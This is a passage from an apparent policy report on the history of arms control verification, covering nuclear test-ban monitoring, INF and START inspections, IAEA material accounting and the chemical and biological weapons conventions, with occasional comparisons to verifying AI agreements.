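Other scientists had been working on a full test ban since 1976, when the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts. They developed methods for countries to exchange seismic data and tested them in trials. Daley notes that some of their ideas became part of the verification system for the full ban that governments negotiated in the 1990s.

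Their experience is good evidence that technical work can start before governments are ready to sign. But Daley considers it an imperfect model for joint testing of AI monitoring, because the work took two decades and relied on arms control institutions that already existed.

### The 1996 ban and its monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Governments negotiated it from 1994 in the Geneva disarmament conference, which could act only by consensus. In August 1996 they failed to reach consensus. The UN General Assembly then adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

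A vote was enough to adopt the test ban treaty, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of them still have not, including China and the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. According to the Arms Control Association, 188 states had signed it by October 2026.

The organisation set up to implement the treaty already runs its monitoring network on a provisional basis. In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026), as this body is known, had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They use four methods:

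- Seismic stations record waves in the ground.
- Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound waves in the oceans.
- Infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere.
- Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases from the air.

The CTBTO's monitoring network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the size that the Geneva scientists aimed to identify underground in 1958. The CTBTO (2026) says this is roughly 3% of the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and that the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

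This is a strong record, but it can't show whether the network has missed smaller explosions. Similarly, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no clear violations of the test-ban treaties, but a review of known cases would not include a test that nobody detected.

### How much certainty is enough?

People can agree on how much doubt the seismic data leave about secret tests and still disagree about whether that doubt matters. An opponent of a test ban can insist that no test escape detection, while a supporter can accept "adequate" verification, which aims to detect only militarily significant violations.

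*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) traces this argument from the earliest proposals for controlling atomic energy to the Reagan administration. It found that states agreed on verification when the most important people at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought workable checks would not cost too much. People who didn't want significant limits tried to block them by making the real difficulties of verification worse.

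Political opposition, as well as doubts about verification, stood in the way of a comprehensive test ban. The Reagan administration announced that a ban was not a priority, even if it could find a satisfactory way to verify one. *The politics of verification* argues that during the negotiations over the Threshold treaty, opponents of a full ban exaggerated the uncertainties in American monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw.

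But some doubts were sincere. One sign of a sincere doubt is that it weakens as monitoring improves. The American demand fell from 20 inspections to seven partly because better instruments left fewer events unidentified, so at least some officials were responding to the evidence. McCone's worry about a hidden series of tests was also reasonable, even if he overestimated the chance that the Soviet Union could carry it out. Supporters of a ban can also change the standard to suit their position, by dismissing any test too small for their instruments to detect as unimportant.

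Gallagher also blames the way the superpowers organised verification. Each side gathered and judged evidence against the other, which encouraged both cheating and spying. Gallagher recommends that rivals make more verification decisions jointly. The Joint Verification Experiment lends this some support, since it gave both sides measurements of the same explosions. However, the two governments still had to decide for themselves how much error they would tolerate.

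### The accusation against China

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. People disagreed about whether he meant explosions or missile flights. He gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear tests (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Experts cited by Losey (2025) in *Experts* warned that if the United States resumed explosive testing, other countries would follow and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. By October 2026 the threat remained, but the United States had not resumed explosive testing.

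In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site, and of muffling the explosion to hide it. China denied this. The CTBTO's network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but they were far too weak for the network to identify their cause. Liang reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the compressional waves were stronger than the shear waves. This can indicate an explosion, but earthquakes sometimes show the same pattern, especially when only one station has good data. NORSAR could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

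The difficulty is the same as in 1963, although the disputed explosion is much smaller. An inspection soon afterwards might have settled the question, and VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, notes that the delay has made checking even harder. The CTBT allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and both the country making the accusation and the country denying it are among the nine that have not ratified it.

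Governments can improve their own monitoring in the meantime. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026), the American nuclear weapons agency, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to help it detect muffled nuclear tests.

The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites. There have been unconfirmed signs of interest. *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, relays a CNN report that China had raised the idea of exchanging visits to nuclear laboratories. The Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), citing Western reports, added that the United States was also willing to discuss visits to test sites. But a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman denied that the two countries were discussing any such exchange, according to Feshchuk (2026) on the Russian state news site Vesti.

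## How did inspectors get inside missile plants, and why did it end?

In July 1963 Khrushchev told American negotiators that he would no longer allow any inspections on Soviet territory. In December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which let up to 30 American inspectors live beside a working Soviet missile factory for as long as thirteen years. The treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and neither could check the other's compliance from outside.

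### Why satellites were not enough

The Soviet SS-20 was the missile that most worried Western Europe. Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that it carried three warheads and could reach as far as Britain and Spain. In 1979 NATO decided to respond by basing American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe, while also offering to negotiate.

These missiles were smaller than the ones in silos and travelled on vehicles, which made them hard to count by satellite. An analyst who saw a launcher in one forest on Monday and a launcher in another forest on Thursday could not tell whether it was the same one.

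The factories were a second problem. A plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty would allow. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars, so even a clear photograph of a canister would not have shown which missile was inside.

### The demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere"

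American officials at first proposed letting inspectors visit, at any time, any site that might be involved in making or storing the banned missiles. As long as the Soviet Union refused, the United States risked nothing by making the proposal. The same had been true of its 1964 inspection plan.

As an agreement came closer, officials in Washington worried, according to Coe and Vaynman, that Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections. Critics called the American inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have entitled Soviet inspectors to visit the factory that made the cereal. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, concluded that the United States had to ask for less.

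Historians disagree about when the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. Coe and Vaynman date the proposal to the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, and write that the United States turned to more limited inspections in 1986. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, dates an "any time and place" proposal to March 1987 and notes that the Americans were surprised when the Soviets accepted it. The later date fits better with the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021), which records that the United States submitted a draft treaty and a comprehensive verification plan that month. Several of the articles that Coe and Vaynman cite on the debate in Washington also date from 1987. If the later date is right, the United States dropped its demand only after the Soviet Union had accepted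 it.

For a time the Soviet Union was more open to inspections than the United States. In April 1987 Gorbachev offered the American secretary of state, George Shultz, more thorough verification than the United States would accept. Gorbachev's chief INF negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, complained that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the factory gates, while the Soviet Union would let them inside. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of these offers were bluffs, but Soviet documents from 1986 show that officials were seriously considering inspections of missile plants.

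The negotiators agreed to station inspectors at the factory gates. At Votkinsk, American inspectors could patrol the perimeter and check any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant. They could also use an X-ray machine, later called CargoScan, to measure a missile inside its closed canister. This was enough to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, because the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. Inspectors would learn that a permitted missile was leaving the factory, but little about how it worked.

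As a safeguard, the inspectors could choose eight canisters a year and have them opened. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. They accepted this risk because reducing it would have exposed more secrets.

Coe and Vaynman credit the United States with devising the sensor, which Sandia National Laboratories had begun working towards in late 1983. But the official history's chapter *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* reports that Soviet negotiators proposed letting inspectors use imaging devices at Votkinsk. Both may be true, since Soviet negotiators could have offered inspectors the right to use equipment that American engineers had built.

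### What Reagan and Gorbachev decided

In 1981, before the United States had deployed any of its new intermediate-range missiles in Europe, Reagan had proposed that both sides give up all such missiles. He also believed, unlike most of his officials, that the world could do without nuclear weapons. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to abolish them all by the end of the century, many American officials wanted to dismiss the proposal as a publicity stunt. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, show from Reagan's diary that he refused to dismiss it, though in his reply to Gorbachev he took up only the intermediate-range missiles.

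In 1987 Reagan overruled his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted to keep some missiles of the banned kind with non-nuclear warheads. This made the treaty easier to verify, because inspectors did not have to establish whether a missile's warhead was nuclear. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had also privately urged Chancellor Helmut Kohl to give up West Germany's Pershing IA missiles. Kohl agreed to do so in August. But Reagan sided with Weinberger against changing the American position on long-range weapons or missile defence.

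Gorbachev had to overcome more opposition. Until early 1987 he insisted on settling intermediate-range missiles, long-range missiles and missile defences together. That February his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that the Soviet Union should negotiate them separately, because Reagan would soon leave office and a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened him. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top political body, agreed the next day.

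In April Gorbachev offered to include the new SS-23 (Oka) missile in the treaty, although its tested range of 400 kilometres was below the treaty's lower limit. His chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, normally attended such negotiations. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Gorbachev kept him out of the meeting until after making the concession, and the next day's press coverage suggested that he had been there throughout. The defence minister, Sergey Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

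The Soviet leadership had already begun to change its mind about inspections. At a Politburo meeting on conventional forces in August 1986, Akhromeyev objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, but the political members outvoted him. A month later the Soviet Union signed the Stockholm Document, which let countries send inspectors to watch each other's large military exercises. That autumn Gorbachev's advisers began to prepare inspection proposals for missiles too.

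Akhromeyev's fear resembled that of the British Admiralty in 1932, which did not want other countries to know how low its stocks were. Unlike their British counterparts, Soviet political leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their generals without giving the United States much military advantage. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that Soviet opposition had mainly been an attempt to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". Inspections might even help Gorbachev learn what his own military industry was doing.

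This is good evidence that leaders can change how severe the trade-off between transparency and security seems without changing what inspectors would see. But the evidence comes partly from memoirs, and Shevardnadze had a reason to portray the generals as defending their own interests.

### What circumstances did

Some people in Moscow doubted the value of nuclear missiles in Europe before Gorbachev did. Savranskaya and Blanton describe Soviet military studies from 1968 and 1972 of how an army would advance across a nuclear battlefield. Official plans assumed 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that even 50 was impossible and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. The 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons also came from the General Staff, although the staff probably expected the United States to refuse.

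The American deployments gave the Soviet Union something to gain from an agreement. The Pershing II could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Gorbachev called it a gun pressed to his country's temple. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet military supported the treaty for this reason and objected mainly to including shorter-range missiles such as the Oka. Gorbachev also wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. By early 1987, Soviet scientists had helped persuade him that Reagan's proposed space-based missile shield was unlikely to work, which made it easier for him to stop insisting on a single package.

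Another Soviet leader might therefore have traded SS-20s for Pershing IIs. It is harder to imagine one giving up the Oka or accepting so many inspectors so soon. But the military's side of the story is incomplete because historians still have no access to the General Staff's archives.

The treaty covered new missiles and unequal arsenals, so neither of the common explanations, settled technology and equal numbers, accounts for it well. The Pershing II had entered service only in 1983, and the Oka was also new. The two sides had very unequal numbers of these missiles, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. The treaty required equal numbers only at the end, when both sides would have none.

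### How the inspections worked

The treaty came into force on 1 June 1988. The two sides checked it in stages:

1. **Data exchange.** Each side told the other how many missiles and launchers it had, what types they were and where it kept them. It updated these figures every six months and gave notice before moving missiles to be destroyed.
2. **Baseline inspections.** From 1 July 1988, teams of up to ten inspectors had 60 days to visit the declared sites and compare what they found with the figures.
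3. **Elimination inspections.** Inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles and launchers.
4. **Closeout inspections.** Inspectors confirmed that a base or other site no longer had any banned missiles or related activity.
5. **Short-notice inspections.** Each side could return to declared or formerly declared sites to check that the missiles had not come back. It could make 20 such visits a year at first, then 15, and finally 10.
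6. **Plant-gate monitoring.** Americans watched the gates at Votkinsk around the clock, and Soviet inspectors watched a former Pershing II rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah.

The inspections required a new American agency, which sent out its own inspectors and escorted Soviet ones. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the agency's official history, records early estimates that it would need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year. Because many of the missiles were in allied countries, both governments also needed those countries' consent to the inspections.

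By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet (including 654 SS-20s) and 846 American. The treaty did not require either side to destroy or count the nuclear warheads, which they could remove first and keep.

The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives figures for the first six years:

| Type of inspection, to June 1994 | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
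|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Total, without plant-gate monitoring | 459 | 275 |

By the end of May 2001, when the right to inspect ran out, the United States had made 540 inspections and the other side 311, according to the American envoy Steven Steiner's speech in *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 851 for the United States, but that is the total for both sides. The United States made more mainly because the Soviet Union had about 130 sites to visit, compared with 31 American ones. Both sides used every short-notice visit they were allowed in those years.

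The X-ray machine at Votkinsk was not ready until early 1990, so for more than a year and a half the inspectors relied on measuring railcars and having canisters opened. The machine then caused the most serious dispute of the inspections. Soviet officials objected to its operating procedures, the X-ray safety rules and the storage of images on magnetic tape. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a missile leaving the plant. The missile's railcar sat in a building under American observation for eight days. On 9 March Soviet officials moved it out, followed by two more, all three unscanned.

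The American secretary of state, James Baker, protested to Shevardnadze. According to Harahan, experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures, and the machine was working by the end of the month. During the dispute, the Americans were still able to inspect the railcars by hand and had the first missile's canister opened, which suggests that it helps to have more than one way of checking the same thing. The episode also shows that Soviet officials still worried about what the sensor might record more than two years after accepting it in principle.

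### Counting warheads under START I and New START

START I, signed in July 1991, cut long-range missiles and bombers instead of banning them. Negotiators borrowed much of the INF inspection system, and American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START I after their INF rights expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. But because START I still allowed some missiles, finding one outside a factory did not prove a violation, and inspectors had to help establish how many missiles there were and how many warheads they carried.

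Because opening every missile would have been impractical, START I negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and every missile of that type counted as carrying that number. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and check that it carried no more warheads than that. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two countries also agreed to share data from missile test flights, which helped each side judge what the other's missiles could do.

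New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. Each side gave every missile an identification number and declared how many warheads it carried. At each base, inspectors received the figures for its missiles and picked one to check. If one missile in twenty carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks a year would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one within a year, and about a 92% chance within five years if the cheating continued.

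The two treaties also counted bombers differently. Under START I, an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles usually counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight, while other bombers counted as one. Under New START, every bomber counted as one. Bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so inspectors would usually have found none to count.

These rules could produce very different totals for the same forces. A hypothetical American force has 100 missiles of a type assigned three warheads, but each carries one. It also has ten bombers that can each carry 16 nuclear cruise missiles.

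| | Warheads on missiles | Weapons for bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number available | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| Counted under START I | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Counted under New START | 100 | 10 | 110 |

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads by this method, compared with 6,000 under START I. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, a paper for the American think tank CSBA, complains that the bomber rule let both countries increase their real numbers, and that Russia did so. This is a fair criticism of the 1,550 figure, but the missile count was more accurate than before, and missiles could strike much faster than bombers.

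New START was less intrusive than its predecessor in other ways. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year and no permanent monitoring at factory gates, so the Americans who left Votkinsk when START I expired in December 2009 did not return.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF ban had no end date, but it applied only to the United States and the states that succeeded the Soviet Union. China, Pakistan and Iran were free to build the same kinds of missile and did so. In 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, complained about this to his American counterpart, and in 2007 he said Russia wanted such missiles in its south and east. That year Russia and the United States jointly proposed that other countries join the treaty, but none agreed to.

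Edelman believes that Russia decided around 2008 to develop missiles with banned ranges. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and later identified the missile as the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres. The United States had given Russia evidence that included the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 report *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

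Russia made accusations of its own, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. Edelman, a former senior Pentagon official, dismisses these accusations as an attempt to distract attention. However, the US Navy fires cruise missiles from similar launchers on its ships, so it was unclear whether those in Romania could do the same. Inspections might have helped to settle the question, but by then neither side had the right to conduct them.

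Inspections ended in 2001, but they might not have caught Russia's violation even if they had continued. Inspectors watched one Russian factory and revisited sites that had once held the banned missiles, so they could have missed a new cruise missile built at a different factory. The United States seems to have detected the missile anyway by watching its tests, but had no way to make Russia give it up.

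President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. The United States and Russia both suspended it in February 2019, and it ended on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both countries have since deployed missiles that the treaty would have banned. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

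### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020, almost six years before the treaty expired, when the United States and Russia paused them because of the pandemic. In early 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it permitted. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped providing data but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. For the treaty's last three years, each side had to judge the other's forces mostly with its own satellites and intelligence.

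The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two sides negotiated, but Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called instead for a new era of arms control that included China. Two days after the expiry, in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

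Those six months passed without formal negotiations. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

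The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such agreements, called this useful but far from enough. It pointed out that the three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without agreeing on any limits. In early December 2026 there were still no negotiations, and no treaty limited the size of American or Russian nuclear forces.

### What leaders could change, and how long it lasted

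In both 1963 and 1987, the leaders' choice of what to limit made verification easier. Kennedy and Khrushchev narrowed the test ban to explosions they could detect from outside. Reagan and Gorbachev widened their agreement from missiles in Europe to all missiles of these ranges worldwide, which removed the need to track how many SS-20s the Soviet Union kept in Asia and could have moved west.

Leaders could also decide how much access to give and how much risk to take. Khrushchev thought a few inspections would amount to spying, while Gorbachev accepted hundreds. Some cheating could have gone undetected under both agreements, but the leaders judged that it would not matter enough to reject either deal.

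Kennedy had no instrument that could distinguish every small underground explosion from an earthquake. Reagan could not have counted mobile missiles by satellite, however much he trusted Gorbachev, and he could not make it safe to open American bases to everyone. The 1987 agreement depended on a 20-centimetre difference in the length of one stage between two missiles, and on a machine that could measure it.

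The leaders who signed the INF Treaty in 1987 also had little control over what their successors would want. That treaty lasted 31 years and New START lasted 15, while the 1963 test ban is still in force after 63 years, partly because it demands less. The test ban lets countries test new warheads underground, whereas the INF Treaty banned the missiles Russia wanted against China. More than a hundred countries have joined the test ban, so its members have less reason to feel that they alone are giving something up.

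The test ban also needs almost no day-to-day cooperation. New START depended on visits and regular exchanges of data, and Russia could stop both in protest over Ukraine without changing its own forces. A government can't protest in the same way by blocking the collection of fallout over another country's territory, because that doesn't require its permission.

How long an agreement lasts is only one measure of its value. The 1963 ban ended its three original members' atmospheric tests, but their arsenals continued to grow and improve. The INF Treaty removed 2,692 missiles from service. For three decades, neither side had missiles of that kind ready to fire at the start of a crisis in Europe, except those Russia deployed in the treaty's last years.

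## How have treaties handled technology that also has civilian uses?

The American inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for a missile that had no civilian use. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are harder to control because a government can make them with much the same equipment used to produce electricity, pesticides or vaccines. States have tried to ban or contain all three, but they have accepted very different checks on each. International inspectors measure nuclear material in civilian plants and visit chemical factories, but none check laboratories for biological weapons.

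### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its officials wanted other countries to be able to use atomic energy without building bombs. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the State Department that spring, concluded that inspections alone would fail. Inspectors in a national uranium plant would have to judge what the government meant to do with the product, and the government could change its mind. The report proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Any national plant of that kind would then be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it.

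Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without them.

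The order of steps was an obstacle because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspection while the United States still had atomic bombs. But Soviet scientists were already working on their own bomb, which they tested in 1949, so better terms might not have changed the outcome.

### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, left nuclear plants under national control and sent inspectors to them. An official explained in a 1967 American document, quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, that intelligence agencies could often locate a nuclear plant, but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection".

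The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA checks, called safeguards. They may still enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two ways of making bomb material, as long as inspectors can follow what happens to the material. The chief American negotiator, William Foster, said that a more comprehensive definition of the banned activities was "not possible".

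West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would use the IAEA to steal nuclear technology. President Johnson tried to reassure such countries by offering to open all peaceful American nuclear plants to the same inspections. The treaty's preamble also endorsed the use of instruments at "certain strategic points", which would limit how much of a plant inspectors had to see. The West Germans also saw an advantage in inspections, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could check that they weren't building a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept these inspections mainly because the nuclear industry is so isolated that an inspector in a reactor learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

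The inspectors' main method is material accounting, which some people now want to adapt for AI chips. The operator records all nuclear material that enters or leaves the plant, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. The plant should contain its opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments. Any difference between this figure and the amount inspectors find is called "material unaccounted for". The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

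| Plutonium over one year, in kilograms (hypothetical) | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20 | 100 |
| Received | 100 | 800 |
| Shipped | 95 | 790 |
| Should remain | 25 | 110 |
| Inspectors find | 24 | 102 |
| Unaccounted for | 1 | 8 |
| Typical measurement error (1% of receipts) | 1 | 8 |

In both plants the gap is no larger than the typical error, so there may be no plutonium missing. But in the large plant, enough for a bomb could also be missing. If inspectors accept a false alarm in one out of every 20 years without theft, a theft must be about 3.3 times the typical error for them to have a 95% chance of noticing it. That is 3.3 kilograms in the small plant but 26 in the large one, enough for three bombs.

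Inspectors therefore supplement accounting by sealing containers, installing cameras and, in the largest plants, measuring the stock much more often than once a year. A state could turn separated plutonium into a bomb within weeks, so the IAEA aims to detect a loss of that material within about a month.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found all of it in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings there and at other sites. Inspectors had no routine access to those buildings because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material in them. They learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

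The accounting had worked as designed, but it covered only what Iraq chose to declare. In 1997 the IAEA's members approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which states also report on their uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. It lets inspectors visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles can reveal what a plant has enriched.

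The protocol revives part of the reasoning behind the Baruch Plan. A hidden enrichment plant is a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors who find one don't have to prove that its owner wanted a bomb. But they still have to find it, and Vaynman and Volpe note that the protocol doesn't include spot checks of conventional military facilities.

Detection may also fail to stop a determined government. In 1992 IAEA inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to allow a special inspection. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

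### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. It defines these weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a suitable quantity. Inspectors could never check the purpose of every chemical in the economy, so negotiators drew up three lists, called schedules, of the chemicals inspectors should watch most closely.

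| Schedule | Civilian use | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | Sarin, a nerve agent | Each state may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Some, usually in modest quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | States declare plants that handle more than a set amount, from one kilogram to one tonne a year |
| 3 | Large-scale industry | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a poison gas in the First World War | States declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |

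Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, although Vaynman and Volpe describe it as a Schedule 3 chemical. It is so common in water treatment and industry that tracking it would be impractical, but using it as a weapon still violates the treaty.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects declared plants to check that their declarations are accurate. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. In the treaty's first 25 years no member did so. A government may fear that the accused state will appear innocent if inspectors arrive too late and find nothing. The United States has also weakened this right with a law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

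Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections from the start of serious negotiations in 1980, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. Negotiators then had to work out how to check thousands of civilian plants without exposing trade secrets or unrelated military work. They settled on "managed access", which lets inspectors enter a site but allows the host to lock documents in a safe and cover sensitive equipment. The OPCW's instruments can also run in a mode that shows only whether a sample contains chemicals from its own database, so inspectors don't learn the rest of a company's formula.

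Chemical companies helped to design these procedures. Vaynman and Volpe give two reasons why the companies came to accept inspectors. The companies were already used to government inspections because their products can poison people and pollute rivers. The industry was also mature, so a visitor was unlikely to discover much that competitors didn't already know. This gives the plateau claim some support, although slower change helped by leaving companies with fewer secrets to protect, not by making chemical weapons easier to recognise.

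### What the chemical ban achieved

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons stockpile, completing the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. Russia had held about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. No other treaty has eliminated such a large declared arsenal of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

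Undeclared weapons have been the main problem. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2017 and 2018, so Syria had either kept some of its sarin or made more.

Britain accuses Russia of using Novichok, a nerve agent, in a 2018 attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain imposed sanctions in July 2026 on seven scientists and two laboratories over this attack and the 2024 death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia has denied responsibility for both. The nerve agent in Salisbury was in a perfume bottle, whereas routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention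 look for industrial-scale production. Novichok agents were also missing from the convention's schedules until members added them after the attack.

The chemical inspections are therefore better at preventing a government from rebuilding a large arsenal than at preventing an assassination. By the standard of "adequate" verification this is reasonable, since a few grams of nerve agent can't change the military balance. Syria's attacks are a more serious failure, because they killed many civilians and the government kept using chemical weapons after investigators blamed it.

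### A biological ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from an American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

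The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) followed in 1972. It bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", without listing the agents or setting any amounts. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

According to Vaynman and Volpe, negotiators deliberately left out verification because it required intrusive inspections that the Soviet Union would not have accepted. The United States had little reason to insist because it had already given up the weapons and assumed that the Soviet Union would also see little value in them.

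That assumption was wrong. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that worked on biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military had been responsible.

Visits didn't settle the matter either. British and American experts who toured Biopreparat sites in 1991 saw large fermenters and a chamber for testing aerosols. This convinced them that they were looking at a weapons programme, but their hosts gave innocent explanations. Russia agreed to further visits in 1992 but never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits ended within a few years.

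### The failed protocol and the talks in 2026

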